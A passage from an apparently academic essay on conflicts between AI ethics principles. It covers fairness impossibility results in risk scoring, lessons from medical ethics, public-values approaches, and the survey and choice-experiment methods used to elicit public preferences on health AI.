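- Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20
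- Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05

Only the first factor differs between the groups, and it depends only on the base rate. If the base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, the court can't have equal false alarm rates, equal predictive value and equal detection rates all at once.

The court could equalise the false alarms by flagging more people in group B, until it wrongly flagged 160 of the 800 there (20%). If the tool still found 160 reoffenders, only half of its flags in that group would be correct. Even if it found all 200, only 56% would be correct (200 out of 360). A flag would then be much weaker evidence against someone in group B than against someone in group A. The change would also detain 120 more people who wouldn't have reoffended, without sparing anyone in group A.

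Alternatively, the court could flag fewer people in group A, until it wrongly flagged only 25 of the 500 who would not reoffend (5%). If 80% of its flags were still to be correct, the tool could find only 100 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 400, so the share of reoffenders it found would differ between the groups. A stricter cut-off might well find more than 100, but then a flag would be correct more often in group A than in group B.

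This dispute arose over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, supports both claims. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. With those base rates, a tool with equal predictive value and equal detection rates for both groups would give Black defendants a false alarm rate about 1.6 times as high as that for white defendants.

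Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions. A score should mean the same in both groups, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend in each. The average score of reoffenders should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of non-reoffenders. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as well as to software.

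The principle "be fair" doesn't determine which condition to drop. Neither do the conditions on balancing from medical ethics, although they would rule out a careless choice. A principlist's best reply is to specify fairness according to what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova notes that American federal courts use one risk score to plan support for offenders, where a high score may be a benefit. Failing to flag someone would then deny them help, so equal detection rates seem the natural reading of fairness. If a flag leads to detention instead, false alarms matter more.

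This narrows the choice but doesn't settle the bail case. A member of group B could accept that false alarms matter most and still object to a policy that detains 120 more people from their group only to make the rates match.

### What medicine has besides principles

Medicine has used ethical principles for decades, however much they leave open. Mittelstadt attributes this to the institutions around the principles. Doctors treating patients rarely appeal to the principles directly. They rely on hospital policies and on precedents from similar cases, which earlier ethical argument has shaped. In 2019 Mittelstadt named four things that medicine had and AI development lacked. Three differences still largely hold in 2026, and the fourth has narrowed.

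**Common aims and duties.** Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health, and they have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI companies still, broadly speaking, owe their main duty to shareholders. This matters less when a hospital makes the decision, because its doctors have duties to their patients no matter who wrote the software. But by then the developer has already decided how much accuracy to give up for explanation, and the hospital can only choose among the resulting systems.

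**Professional history.** The American Medical Association adopted its first code of ethics in 1847. Later abuses, including Nazi experiments on prisoners and the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States, led to formal rules for research. AI developers come from many disciplines and still have no comparable body of past cases that everyone in the field accepts as lessons.

Medicine has proven methods for turning principles into requirements and testing them on hard cases, including ethics committees, licensing boards and peer review. AI has more proposals for such methods than it did in 2019, such as the boards Taddeo and colleagues proposed for defence, but few have a record of working. Alami and colleagues rated most health frameworks as hard to put into practice.

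**Accountability.** A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose their licence. Software engineers generally need no licence. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on engineers' and students' decisions. Research on other professions found that codes had no discernible effect unless organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. The law has changed more than the profession. The European Union's AI Act, still a proposal when Bak and colleagues wrote in 2022, is now in force, and the European Commission can fine companies that provide general-purpose models.

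Legal accountability makes companies take requirements seriously, but it can also worsen conflicts between those requirements. Bak and colleagues warned that the proposed Act would require health AI to use high-quality data covering the relevant patient groups. Developers can't meet that requirement without broad access to health records, which strict privacy rules prevent. Bak and colleagues argue that a country wastes public money if it spends heavily on health AI while closely restricting access to data. They don't say how much privacy to give up, but recommend that countries decide this through a fair and inclusive process.

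### What practitioners report

The CSIRO interviews give some idea of how people who build AI systems see such conflicts. Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, privacy and security in 17, and fairness in only 10.

Several interviewees described giving up some of one value to gain more of another. Removing personal information or adding noise to protect privacy can make a model less accurate, and one interviewee called "this privacy and utility trade-off" a constant challenge for the team. Finding out who is accountable for a failure may require sensitive information that the parties don't want to share. For some medical uses, developers may have to restrict the data to one ethnic group to get a system that works at all.

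The interviewees also resolved similar conflicts in different ways. One team had chosen a model that performed slightly worse because its predictions were easier to explain. Another interviewee thought explanations were useful only until people had established how often a system worked. On accountability, one interviewee held the creators of a technology as responsible as its users, while another said developers couldn't control whether a system still worked in ten years. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that designers and developers shouldn't have to weigh the risks and benefits alone. The interviewees were volunteers and contacts at one research agency, so the figures can't be generalised to the industry, but they disagreed even though they worked for the same employer and discussed the same eight principles.

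Part of the trouble may lie with the people who use the principles. *Ethics of AI* (Khan, Badshah and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 27 studies and identified two significant obstacles to adopting AI ethics: vague principles and a lack of ethical knowledge. Better training could help with the lack of knowledge, and perhaps teach people to specify a vague principle well.

Research on health care is more pessimistic. Ratti, Morrison and Jakab (2025), in *Ethical and social considerations of applying artificial intelligence in healthcare*, examined 164 recent papers and 20 earlier reviews and found many trade-offs, including those between openness and privacy, between fairness and accuracy, and between trust and safety in chatbots that care for elderly people. One paper discussed an app that collects sensitive data about healthy children. Collecting the data puts each child's privacy at some risk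 but could help children as a group, since doctors often have to work out a child's dose from the adult one.

Ratti and colleagues conclude that general principles are uninformative for practitioners. They had to create new categories for many of the issues they found, such as doctors losing their skills, whereas Gorelik and colleagues fit every issue under the four medical principles. The two findings are largely compatible, because a principle can be broad enough to cover an issue and still give no guidance on it. But only 23 of the 164 papers Ratti and colleagues reviewed were empirical, so their conclusion about practitioners rests mostly on what academics have written.

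Khashu (2026), in *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows*, argues that organisations without explicit ways of managing trade-offs deal with them ad hoc. This is the most direct claim about what happens inside health systems. It is plausible, and Khashu works for HCA Healthcare, an American hospital company, but the paper is conceptual and reports no data, so it does not show how often hospitals do this.

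### When better engineering removes the conflict

Engineers can answer much of this by pointing out that many tensions aren't strict trade-offs and that better design could remove them. Whittlestone and colleagues agree, and see this as a reason to identify tensions early, so that researchers know what to work on.

The Royal Free case supports the engineers more than the critics. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act, partly because it hadn't adequately told patients that it would use their data in the test, as WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017) records. The trust had also failed to show that handing over 1.6 million records was necessary and proportionate, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The regulator asked the trust for a proper legal basis, a privacy impact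 assessment and an audit, not for a choice between privacy and kidney patients, as the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) sets out. The trust could have told patients about the test and justified each category of records, and it might still have detected kidney injury as well or nearly as well.

A CSIRO interviewee gave the example of software that lets research institutions around the world analyse genetic data together without handing it over. It does this by splitting the work across many machines, each of which uses only a portion of the genome. The engineers split the work for speed, so they gained the extra privacy without giving anything up.

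In both examples, the threat to privacy came from something the project didn't need, such as surplus records or a single central copy of the data. Engineering and better management work well in such cases if the solution is ready when the decision has to be made and the organisation can afford it.

They work less well when the feature that serves one value also harms the other. Differential privacy adds random noise to data or results so that nobody can learn much about any one person. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. Datta and colleagues cite a finding that it reduced the reported population of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by an average of 34%, and such figures help determine how much federal money a community gets. Engineers can distribute the noise more cleverly, but noise protects people by making figures less exact, and the same amount distorts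 a small community's figures far more than a large one's.

The fairness conflict is even harder to remove, because Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no scoring method can remove it. Even meeting their three conditions roughly requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. It may be possible to correct the base rates. Courts usually measure reoffending by new arrests, so if the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, better records would change the measured gap between the groups.

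Better prediction also reduces the harm, though it doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose engineers improve the court's tool until it finds 95% of reoffenders in each group and 95% of its flags are correct. It would then wrongly flag 25 of the 500 non-reoffenders in group A (5%) and 10 of the 800 in group B (1.25%). The court would wrongly detain 35 people instead of 140, but it would still have to decide whether non-reoffenders in group A should face four times the risk of wrongful detention.

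## The case for asking the public

Better prediction would reduce the number of people a court wrongly detains, and careful specification would rule out the worst ways of buying a diagnostic system. In both cases someone still has to decide how much one value should count against another. A common proposal is to ask the public. The argument for it has five premises, some moral and some empirical:

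1. After people have applied the principles carefully, more than one option is often still acceptable (moral).
2. Choosing among those options means deciding how much weight each value should get (mostly a point of logic).
3. Developers and experts have no special authority over those weights (moral).
4. The people whom a system affects have to live with the results (empirical), and this gives them a claim to a say (moral).
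5. Researchers can find out what those people think once they understand the choice (empirical).

The conclusion is that these people's informed judgements should count in the decision.

### How well the premises hold up

The example of the hospital's two careful teams makes it plausible that more than one option can be acceptable. A convinced utilitarian would disagree, holding that the right system is whichever produces the most well-being. But a public hospital also has to justify its choice to patients who aren't utilitarians. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that no ethical theory is universally accepted. They use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Utilitarians think one must divert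 it, while some philosophers who put duties before consequences think that would be wrong. A strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin to give all six people the same chance of survival. Savulescu and colleagues think public attitudes should shape policy much more where reasonable people disagree like this than where there is ethical consensus.

The hospital needs weights only if its decision should respond to what is at stake for people, a small moral assumption that few would reject. Without that assumption, the hospital could choose between two acceptable systems by tossing a coin. It would do nothing forbidden, but it would ignore that the systems harm different patients in different ways.

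The claim that experts have no special authority over the weights is more controversial. Savulescu and colleagues expect policymakers to be better informed and more competent moral judges than ordinary people. But they note that ethical theories rest partly on philosophers' intuitions about cases. Philosophers may have very unusual backgrounds, and the framing of a case can sway them too. Policymakers can also pick ethicists who already agree with them. These points suggest that the hospital should listen to an ethicist's arguments without letting the ethicist decide how many missed diagnoses to accept for the sake of an explanation, though they don't show that the public is better at moral judgement.

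Patients live with the results of the hospital's choice, and most people would accept that this gives them some claim to a say. But the people a system affects are not the same group as the public. A court's risk score matters most to defendants and to anyone a released defendant might harm, and a national survey would include few of either. In *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence*, a report for the Nuffield Foundation, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) use the plural "publics" partly to avoid concentrating on dominant attitudes at the expense of people at the margins. The hospital would have to make a special effort to hear from patients with two illnesses, who made up only a tenth of its trial.

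What researchers ask partly determines whether they can find out people's informed judgements. In research on driverless cars that Savulescu and colleagues discuss, 76% of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives in an unavoidable crash. But when participants rated, from 1 to 100, how willing they would be to buy different cars, a car that would protect them and their families got 50 and one that would sacrifice them got 19. Participants answered as citizens in the first case and as buyers in the second, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean they were confused. Their answer as citizens is the one that bears on what rule all cars should follow. Savulescu and colleagues also want researchers to check that respondents understand the facts, have time to reflect, and give the same answer when irrelevant details of the wording change.

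People who accept the argument still disagree about what to ask. Some would start from values that nearly everyone holds, and others would ask about the trade-off itself.

### Starting from values people already share

Nelson's essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* proposes that AI policy start from public values on which there is consensus. Experts and computer scientists wrote most AI ethics principles, whereas public values developed through a long history of political conflict and compromise. Nelson traces several American regulators to such values. Widespread dismay at quack medicines, polluted air and traffic deaths led to the agencies that now regulate drugs, the environment and road safety. Governments acted on cars and plastics only after severe harm, and Nelson wants them to act earlier on AI.

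The evidence that such values exist comes from a survey of US citizens in *Public values* (Bozeman, 2019), which separated consensus values from contested ones. Nelson expects that many more goals would have more than 90% support in smaller jurisdictions, such as individual states, than in this national survey.

In a recent book, Nelson and Bozeman set out nine public values for assessing new technologies. Four concern how a state treats its citizens: civil liberties, equal rights, the rule of law and democratic government. The other five are national security, public safety, widely shared prosperity, public health and a healthy environment. Policymakers could use the list to look for risks and opportunities in AI, and companies could build it into their social responsibility standards. Regulators and judges could treat the values as part of the public interest when settling disputes. Nelson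 also links seven policy ideas to public values.

| Policy idea | Values that Nelson links to it |
|---|---|
| Conspicuous labels on deepfakes of real people, events or important public issues, with criminal penalties for spreading unlabelled ones | Public safety, democratic governance |
| Criminal liability for chatbot providers whose products help or encourage people to commit violent crimes or suicide | Public safety |
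| Notice to people when an automated process makes important decisions about them, such as on loans or insurance, and a quick appeal to a human | Due process, equal rights |
| Community benefit plans for major data centres | Shared prosperity, environmental health |
| Substantial community and employee representation on AI companies' boards | Public safety, shared prosperity, environmental health |
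| Large-scale computing at state universities for publicly oriented science | Public safety, national security, shared prosperity |
| Training for vulnerable workers, and education about the dangers of AI in politics | Public safety, shared prosperity, democratic governance |

Some of these ideas are much more specific than a typical AI ethics principle. A lender could tell whether it had complied with the rule on notice and appeal. If the hospital adopted a similar rule, it would have to tell patients about the software and offer them a doctor's review, whichever system it bought.

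### Whether shared values are any less abstract

It is hard to get from values to policies. Nelson's objection to AI ethics principles is that everyone supports "fairness" in the abstract but people disagree vehemently about affirmative action. People who support "equal rights" disagree about it just as vehemently. Privacy and public safety are also as general as the principles they are supposed to help. One person who cares about public safety might want chatbot companies to face criminal liability, while another might fear that companies would then stop their chatbots from discussing suicide at all, even with people who need help.

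Laws based on public values can have the same limitation. Nelson cites Texas as one of the states leading on AI regulation because it prohibits developing AI systems for discriminatory purposes. That law addresses a clear wrong, but nobody designed the court's risk tool to disadvantage group A, so it doesn't determine which measure of fairness the court should equalise.

Bozeman also tested whether people apply the values they profess. He gave respondents vignettes, short descriptions of a decision, and compared the values they expressed with those they acted on. Respondents agreed widely on a handful of values, but their responses to the vignettes were inconsistent. People may hold the values less firmly than they say, or the vignettes may have involved competing values and respondents sensibly traded some of one for another.

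*Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?* (2025) describes a choice experiment in which Americans generally preferred the democratic principles of rule of law, political equality and freedom of expression, but those preferences depended partly on economic well-being. Knowing that someone supports free expression is therefore not enough to predict what they would give up for it.

Nelson concedes that such disagreements are common when a technology is new, but replies that values take on specific meaning through politics. Experts can't say in advance what goals citizens will have or which arrangements will best protect them, so governments have to experiment. He wants US states to try different rules and learn from the ones that fail. He also calls for more support for deliberation, in which citizens learn about a technology, discuss it and work out their priorities. He expects the positions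 they reach to be more stable than answers to an opinion poll.

This reply is partly persuasive, because a value with a long political history comes with laws and court decisions about what it requires, much as medical ethics comes with past cases. Officials who apply due process to automated loan decisions can draw on older rules about notice and appeal, whereas a principle that a company published last year has no such history. But there are few precedents when a technology creates a new choice, and political trial and error is slow. The hospital has to buy a system this year, and its patients would suffer from any mistake.

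Public values can also be hard to identify. In *Public Values Theory*, Bozeman and Fukumoto (2019) list this as one of three problems in the field, and recommend historical studies and studies that follow values over time. Such studies should help more with long-standing values than with a question nobody has faced before.

Deliberation is the most useful part of Nelson's reply for the hospital, but it changes people's task to judging a trade-off. Citizens discussing whether to accept 28 more missed diagnoses in return for explanations may well disagree. Consensus values can give them a shared vocabulary and a list of things to consider, but the decision depends on their judgement of the case.

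### Asking about the trade-off itself

In their paper on the limits of principles, Whittlestone and colleagues argue that resolving strict trade-offs requires "extensive public engagement". In their Nuffield report, they turn their four tensions into questions that people could discuss. One is when it is acceptable to use an algorithm that is more accurate on average but does worse for a particular subgroup. Another is which skills should always remain in human hands, even if a machine could take them over.

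Whittlestone and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis can produce useful data on such questions, but they warn against treating the result as the answer. The method converts every gain and loss into one unit, such as money, and recommends a policy if the gains are larger. The hospital could ask everyone affected how much they value accuracy and explanation, then add up the answers. But values are vague, numbers can hide controversial judgements, and putting a price on something can change people's attitude to it.

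They recommend public deliberation instead, with experts and moderators guiding small groups of citizens through the dispute. The process should give everyone with a stake a voice and aim for trade-offs compatible with the rights of the people affected. The decision may be imperfect, but the people who make it should be able to defend it in public.

Researchers in empirical bioethics, which combines evidence about people's moral views with ethical argument, have worked out how such judgements could inform policy. Savulescu and colleagues propose "collective reflective equilibrium in practice", which adapts the method Beauchamp took from Rawls but begins with the public's judgements rather than those of one careful thinker. Researchers first collect these judgements and discard any that depend on a passing mood, the framing of the question or an unrepresentative sample. Where possible, a citizens'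 jury then discusses the issue. Finally, a group that may include policymakers, ethicists, scientists and members of the public tests the judgements against the main ethical theories and principles. A judgement that fits more of them has a stronger claim to shape policy.

Savulescu and colleagues apply this to the Moral Machine, an online study that collected over 40 million data points on whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. Participants preferred saving more people over fewer. Utilitarians would agree, and so would people choosing a rule without knowing whether they would be passengers or pedestrians. Participants also preferred sparing women over men, which has little support in any of the theories Savulescu and colleagues consider.

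Ethical theories disagree about the preference for sparing the young. Utilitarians favour younger people because they have more well-being ahead of them. A German government commission prohibited any distinction by age or other personal features, in line with the Kantian idea that everyone has equal dignity. Savulescu and colleagues have no set method for resolving such cases, but suggest that policymakers could give more weight to the theories that better reflect the public's views. The public would then have the most influence where ethical argument doesn't settle the question, as the case for consulting it requires.

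### Four roles for a public judgement

Saying that a public judgement should "count" leaves open what it should be used for, and different uses need different evidence.

People's judgements can rule out an option. Nelson cites Pew Research polling in which few Americans supported using AI to advise people about faith in God, match couples or govern the country. A government could drop plans for an AI ruler because of such a result, even if it did not know how people weigh efficiency against democracy. The rejection should be broad and firm, because a narrow majority might depend on how the pollster worded the question. It should also apply to the policy itself, since people can dislike AI matchmakers without wanting to ban them.

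Setting weights takes more precise evidence. If the hospital buys the explainable system, it will miss 28 more diagnoses for every 1,000 patients with the disease. Someone who would accept at most 10 more in return for explanations should favour the opaque system, and someone who would accept 40 should favour the explainable one. The hospital therefore needs to know how many people would accept 28. People also need to understand what a missed diagnosis would mean for a patient, or their answers will reveal little about the weight they would give it on reflection.

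A single person can expose a neglected concern. If one patient points out that an explanation on a screen is useless to someone who can't read it, the hospital can assess the point on its merits, even if no one else has thought of it. Surveys can also reveal neglected concerns. *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services* (2022) reports that four in five Australians valued human contact and discretion in these services more than any speed, accuracy or convenience AI might bring. None of the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues found in AI guidelines is specifically about human contact. But the Australian question grouped several benefits on each side, so the answers don't show how much accuracy alone people would give up to see a person.

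Finally, public judgements can help predict whether people would accept a policy. Even badly informed opinions matter here, because the people who hold them can still refuse to use a system. In the driverless-car research that Savulescu and colleagues discuss, participants said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to save the greatest number of people. A rule that most people endorse could therefore keep safer cars off the road, unless the government also offered incentives or made the cars compulsory. Acceptance is weak evidence that a policy is right, though. Verdiesen, Dignum and van den Hoven point out that participatory deliberation produces socially accepted results but does not ensure that they are morally acceptable.

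Bioethicists often consult the public without making clear why. *‘Why Do You Ask?’* (2025) distinguishes four purposes: spotting issues, shaping messages so that people comply and society stays stable, getting moral guidance, and procedural fairness. Procedural fairness is a reason to consult people whatever they answer. A hospital choosing between two AI systems, for example, may owe its patients a hearing even if it ends up buying the one they liked less. If the hospital consults patients to shape its messages, it has already made its choice, and it would mislead them by presenting their answers as the reason for that choice.

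### Why principles and rights still set limits

The Australian researchers mention calls to "complement" ethical frameworks with evidence about what the public thinks and values. Complementing a framework means adding to it, so principles and rights still apply after the public has answered. The public can rule out more options or choose among those that remain, but it can't bring back one that violates someone's rights.

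If most patients voted to give explanations only to people who pay extra, the hospital should refuse, even if the majority was large, because it has to treat everyone affected impartially. Savulescu and colleagues make the same point about driverless cars. In smaller studies of similar dilemmas, some people discriminated by race, social class or disability. A preference for saving one's own ethnic group should have no influence on policy, however strong it is. Views that now look like prejudice, such as the belief that women are subordinate to men, were once almost universal.

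Vague principles are a reason to consult the public, but they also make these limits vague. A hospital that dislikes the public's answer could claim that it breaches a limit. Some limits are firm because legislatures or courts have defined them, as with laws against racial discrimination. Where limits are less clear, the hospital should publish them before consulting the public, so that patients know which options are open and can challenge the limits.

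## How public values are elicited

Once the hospital has published its limits, it can ask people about the remaining options. It wants to know whether they would accept 28 more missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients with the disease in return for explanations. Researchers could ask this directly in a survey, infer the answer from people's decisions in a choice experiment, or give a citizens' jury several weeks to consider it. These methods measure different things and are prone to different errors.

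### Ratings and forced choices

When a survey uses a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, so researchers can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the true figure. If 55% of 1,000 randomly chosen people prefer the explainable system, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Many surveys instead use online panels of volunteers. These are cheaper, but the volunteers may well be more comfortable with technology than the general population, which could bias the results of a survey about AI.

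The Australian survey on human contact in care, *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services*, combined an online panel of 1,950 main respondents with a probability sample of another 2,498 people, who answered some of the same questions. The researchers weighted the panel to resemble the probability sample in behaviour and lifestyle as well as social background, so a respondent from an under-represented group counted for more than one person. Weighting corrects for the differences researchers have measured, but may not correct for others.

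The simplest method is to ask people to rate each principle's importance, say from one to five. Like the answers in Bozeman's survey of public values, these ratings don't show what people would give up, because a respondent can give both accuracy and transparency a five.

*Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how little ratings can reveal about priorities. The study is about factory-made traditional remedies, not AI, but it compares two ways of asking the same 198 doctors about their priorities. When the doctors rated seven factors separately, each factor got between 12.6% and 15.8% of the total score, close to the 14.3% that equal shares would give. When they chose between pairs of described treatments, the safety of the fetus had more influence than the other six factors together. Previous experience with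 the medicine came fourth in the ratings and last in the choices.

Yao and colleagues point out that people rate factors one at a time but have to weigh them against each other when they choose. Some people also give high scores to everything, or give the answer that looks best. The choices shouldn't be taken as what the doctors really thought, but they are closer to the decision faced by a hospital that has to give something up.

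A forced-choice question makes people pick one option, as in "Should the hospital buy the system that finds more cases or the one that explains its results?" Respondents to this question have to guess how many more cases the first system finds. Adding numbers helps, though the wording still matters. The hospital could correctly say that the two systems detect 95.3% and 92.5% of cases, which sounds like a small difference, or that the explainable one misses 60% more cases, which sounds like a large one. Researchers can give each version to a random half of the sample, and if the halves answer differently, the result depends partly on the wording.

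Asking people to rank several options can give more information per question, but the answers may be less reliable. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) reports a British survey that included both ranking tasks and choices between pairs. The rankings were so much noisier that the researchers left them out of the analysis.

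Even a well-worded forced choice tests only one level of harm, such as 28 more missed diagnoses. The hospital could ask each of several groups about a different number, and a choice experiment extends this idea by varying several features at once.

### Building a choice experiment

Researchers describe an option by its features, which they call attributes. The values an attribute can take are called its levels. For the hospital, the share of cases a system detects is one attribute, with levels such as 85%, 90% and 95%. Whether the system explains its results is another, with the levels yes and no.

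Yao and colleagues drew up eight candidate attributes from earlier research, interviewed 25 doctors about them and consulted seven experts. They dropped insurance coverage because it overlapped with whether the patient could afford the medicine. Leaving out a relevant attribute is also risky, because respondents may make their own assumptions about it. If the hospital doesn't mention price, some people will assume that the more accurate system costs more, and their answers will partly reflect that guess.

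The levels have to differ enough to matter. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a tutorial on the method, gives the example of a quit-smoking app, where the difference between user ratings of 4.8 and 4.7 stars is less relevant to people than the difference between 4.8 and 4.

The number of possible questions grows quickly as attributes and levels are added. Yao and colleagues had four attributes with three levels and three with two, which gives 3⁴ × 2³ = 648 treatments and 209,628 possible pairs. They used software to select 36 pairs that still allowed them to estimate the weight of each attribute efficiently, and split these into three questionnaires of 12. A thirteenth question repeated an earlier pair with the options swapped, and the researchers excluded anyone who changed their answer. After this and other checks, 198 of 237 questionnaires remained.

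They also used a rule of thumb for the minimum sample size, 500*c*/(*ta*), where *c* is the largest number of levels, *t* the number of questions per person and *a* the number of options per question. This gives 500 × 3/(12 × 2), or 63 people for each questionnaire and 189 in all. Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed, but people get tired.

The doctors couldn't answer "neither". This suited a study of how doctors choose among these medicines once they are considering one, but it would be a poor design for a hospital that might not buy any AI system. Patients who wanted no AI would still have to pick a system, and their answers would look like support for it.

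### From choices to weights

To turn choices into weights, researchers assume that each option has a utility, a number for how attractive it is to the person choosing. *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), a textbook, divides utility into a part that the researcher can model and a part that the researcher treats as random. The modelled part, *V*, is usually a sum in which each attribute contributes its level multiplied by a weight. In the logit model, the most common way of analysing such data, the probability that someone chooses option A over option B is:

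P(A) = exp(*V*<sub>A</sub>) / [exp(*V*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*V*<sub>B</sub>)]

Here exp(*V*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *V*. With more than two options, the denominator has one such term for each option. The probability of choosing an option rises with its summed utility. A computer searches for the weights that make people's actual choices most probable.

Suppose the hospital runs such an experiment and finds that each percentage point of accuracy, meaning the share of cases detected, adds 0.04 to utility and that an explanation adds 0.6. These numbers are invented. The utilities of its two systems are:

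- Opaque system: 0.04 × 95.3 = 3.812
- Explainable system: 0.04 × 92.5 + 0.6 = 4.3

The probability of choosing the explainable system is exp(4.3)/[exp(4.3) + exp(3.812)], or about 62%.

Dividing one weight by the other gives an exchange rate. An explanation is worth 0.6/0.04 = 15 points of accuracy. If the explainable system's detection rate were 15 points lower than the opaque one's, the two utilities would be equal and the model would predict an even split. That gap would mean 150 more missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients with the disease, while the hospital is asking people to accept only 28. Researchers often do the same calculation with money. *Using discrete choice experiment to investigate public preferences for osteoporosis community-level management*, for example, divides each weight by the weight on cost to estimate how much people would pay for a service.

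The 62% could mean that 62% of people firmly want explanations and the rest firmly don't, or that nearly everyone is slightly in favour but wavers. The basic model can't distinguish between these cases because it gives everyone the same weights. Yao and colleagues used a mixed logit model, which also estimates how much the weights vary from person to person.

The size of the weights can mislead too, because it depends on how consistently people choose. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides, *Multinomial logit*, include a scale factor that multiplies every utility. As the factor approaches zero, people choose at random, and as it becomes very large, they always choose the option with the higher modelled utility. Researchers can't separate the factor from the weights using choices alone. A second group of patients might have the same priorities but answer in a hurry, so that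 the weights came out as 0.02 and 0.3. The predicted share for the explainable system would fall to 56%, and someone who compared 0.3 with 0.6 might conclude that this group cared half as much about explanations. But an explanation would still be worth 15 points of accuracy to them. When comparing groups, researchers should therefore use the ratios of the weights, not the raw weights.

The simple model also assumes that an explanation adds 0.6 however accurate the system is. That may be wrong, since patients might value explanations more when a system makes many mistakes and a doctor could use the explanations to catch them. Researchers can test for this if they plan for it when they select the pairs.

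### Why the range of levels matters

Many studies summarise their results by giving each attribute a percentage for its relative importance. The formula is:

Importance of attribute *k* = (highest utility of *k* − lowest utility of *k*) / (sum of these ranges over all attributes)

The ranges depend on the levels the researchers chose. Suppose the hospital runs its experiment twice, with the same weights of 0.04 and 0.6 but different levels of accuracy.

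| Accuracy levels shown | Utility range of accuracy | Utility range of explanation | Importance of accuracy | Importance of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 95% | 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% | 60% |
| 65% to 95% | 30 × 0.04 = 1.2 | 0.6 | 67% | 33% |

Explanation matters more than accuracy in the first version, while accuracy matters twice as much as explanation in the second, even though respondents' priorities are the same in both. A researcher could therefore get a preferred result by choosing which levels to show. The exchange rate is more reliable, because an explanation is worth 15 points of accuracy in both versions. But the first version never showed respondents a gap of more than 10 points, so the figure of 15 would rest on the assumption that people react to large losses of accuracy in the same way as to small ones.

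The study of Chinese medicines shows the same effect. Yao and colleagues report that fetal safety accounted for 71% of the total importance, but applying the formula to their published weights gives 62%. The higher figure comes from adding the weights for "no effect" on the fetus (3.074) and "minor effect" (1.954), although the range is only 3.074, from "significant effect" (zero) to "no effect". If the experiment had left out "significant effect", the range would have been 3.074 − 1.954 = 1.12 and fetal safety's share would have been 38%, assuming the other weights stayed the same. Fetal safety ranks first in every calculation, so its ranking is more reliable than its percentage.

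Research on health AI has the same problem. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, mention an experiment in which accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% and diagnosis took 0, 15 or 30 minutes. They suggest that the narrow range of times may have made time look less important than it was. The number of levels can also matter. Earlier research cited in the tutorial on digital health products suggests that giving an attribute more levels than the others raises its measured importance.

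### What published experiments leave out

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 28 choice experiments on health AI, described in 27 papers published between 2021 and 2026. The samples ranged from 39 people to more than 2,000, and the experiments had between three and eight attributes, most often six. The researchers checked each paper against a 26-item list of what such studies should report. On average the papers reported 84% of the items, and four reported all of them.

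All 27 papers explained their purpose and attributes, but many left out information that readers need to check the results. Only 10 identified which effects their design could estimate, 14 covered randomisation, and 15 reported how well the model performed. Twenty of the 28 experiments examined whether preferences differed between people, but only one examined whether some respondents answered less consistently than others. Some of the reported differences between groups may therefore be differences in attention.

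The 84% average measures how fully the papers reported their methods. A researcher may randomise properly but forget to report it, or state a formula in full but misapply it, as happened with the 71% figure. *Evidence mapping of preference elicitation for non-pharmaceutical interventions targeting respiratory viral transmission*, a 2026 plan for another review, notes that no validated tool exists for judging the quality of health choice experiments, so reviewers assess completeness of reporting instead.

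All 28 experiments were limited by their use of hypothetical choices, and none compared these choices with what people later did. They were also limited to the attributes that the researchers chose to ask about. Usability features, such as how a system presents its results, filled 60 of the 163 attribute slots, although respondents usually cared more about effectiveness. A respondent who thinks the real issue is who owns the software cannot express this by choosing between A and B.

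### A citizens' jury, from invitation to vote

Members of a citizens' jury can raise such an issue, as those on the 2023 Australian jury did. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes the jury as the first nationally representative deliberation to produce general recommendations on AI in health care. The jurors had to decide under what circumstances, "if any", Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease.

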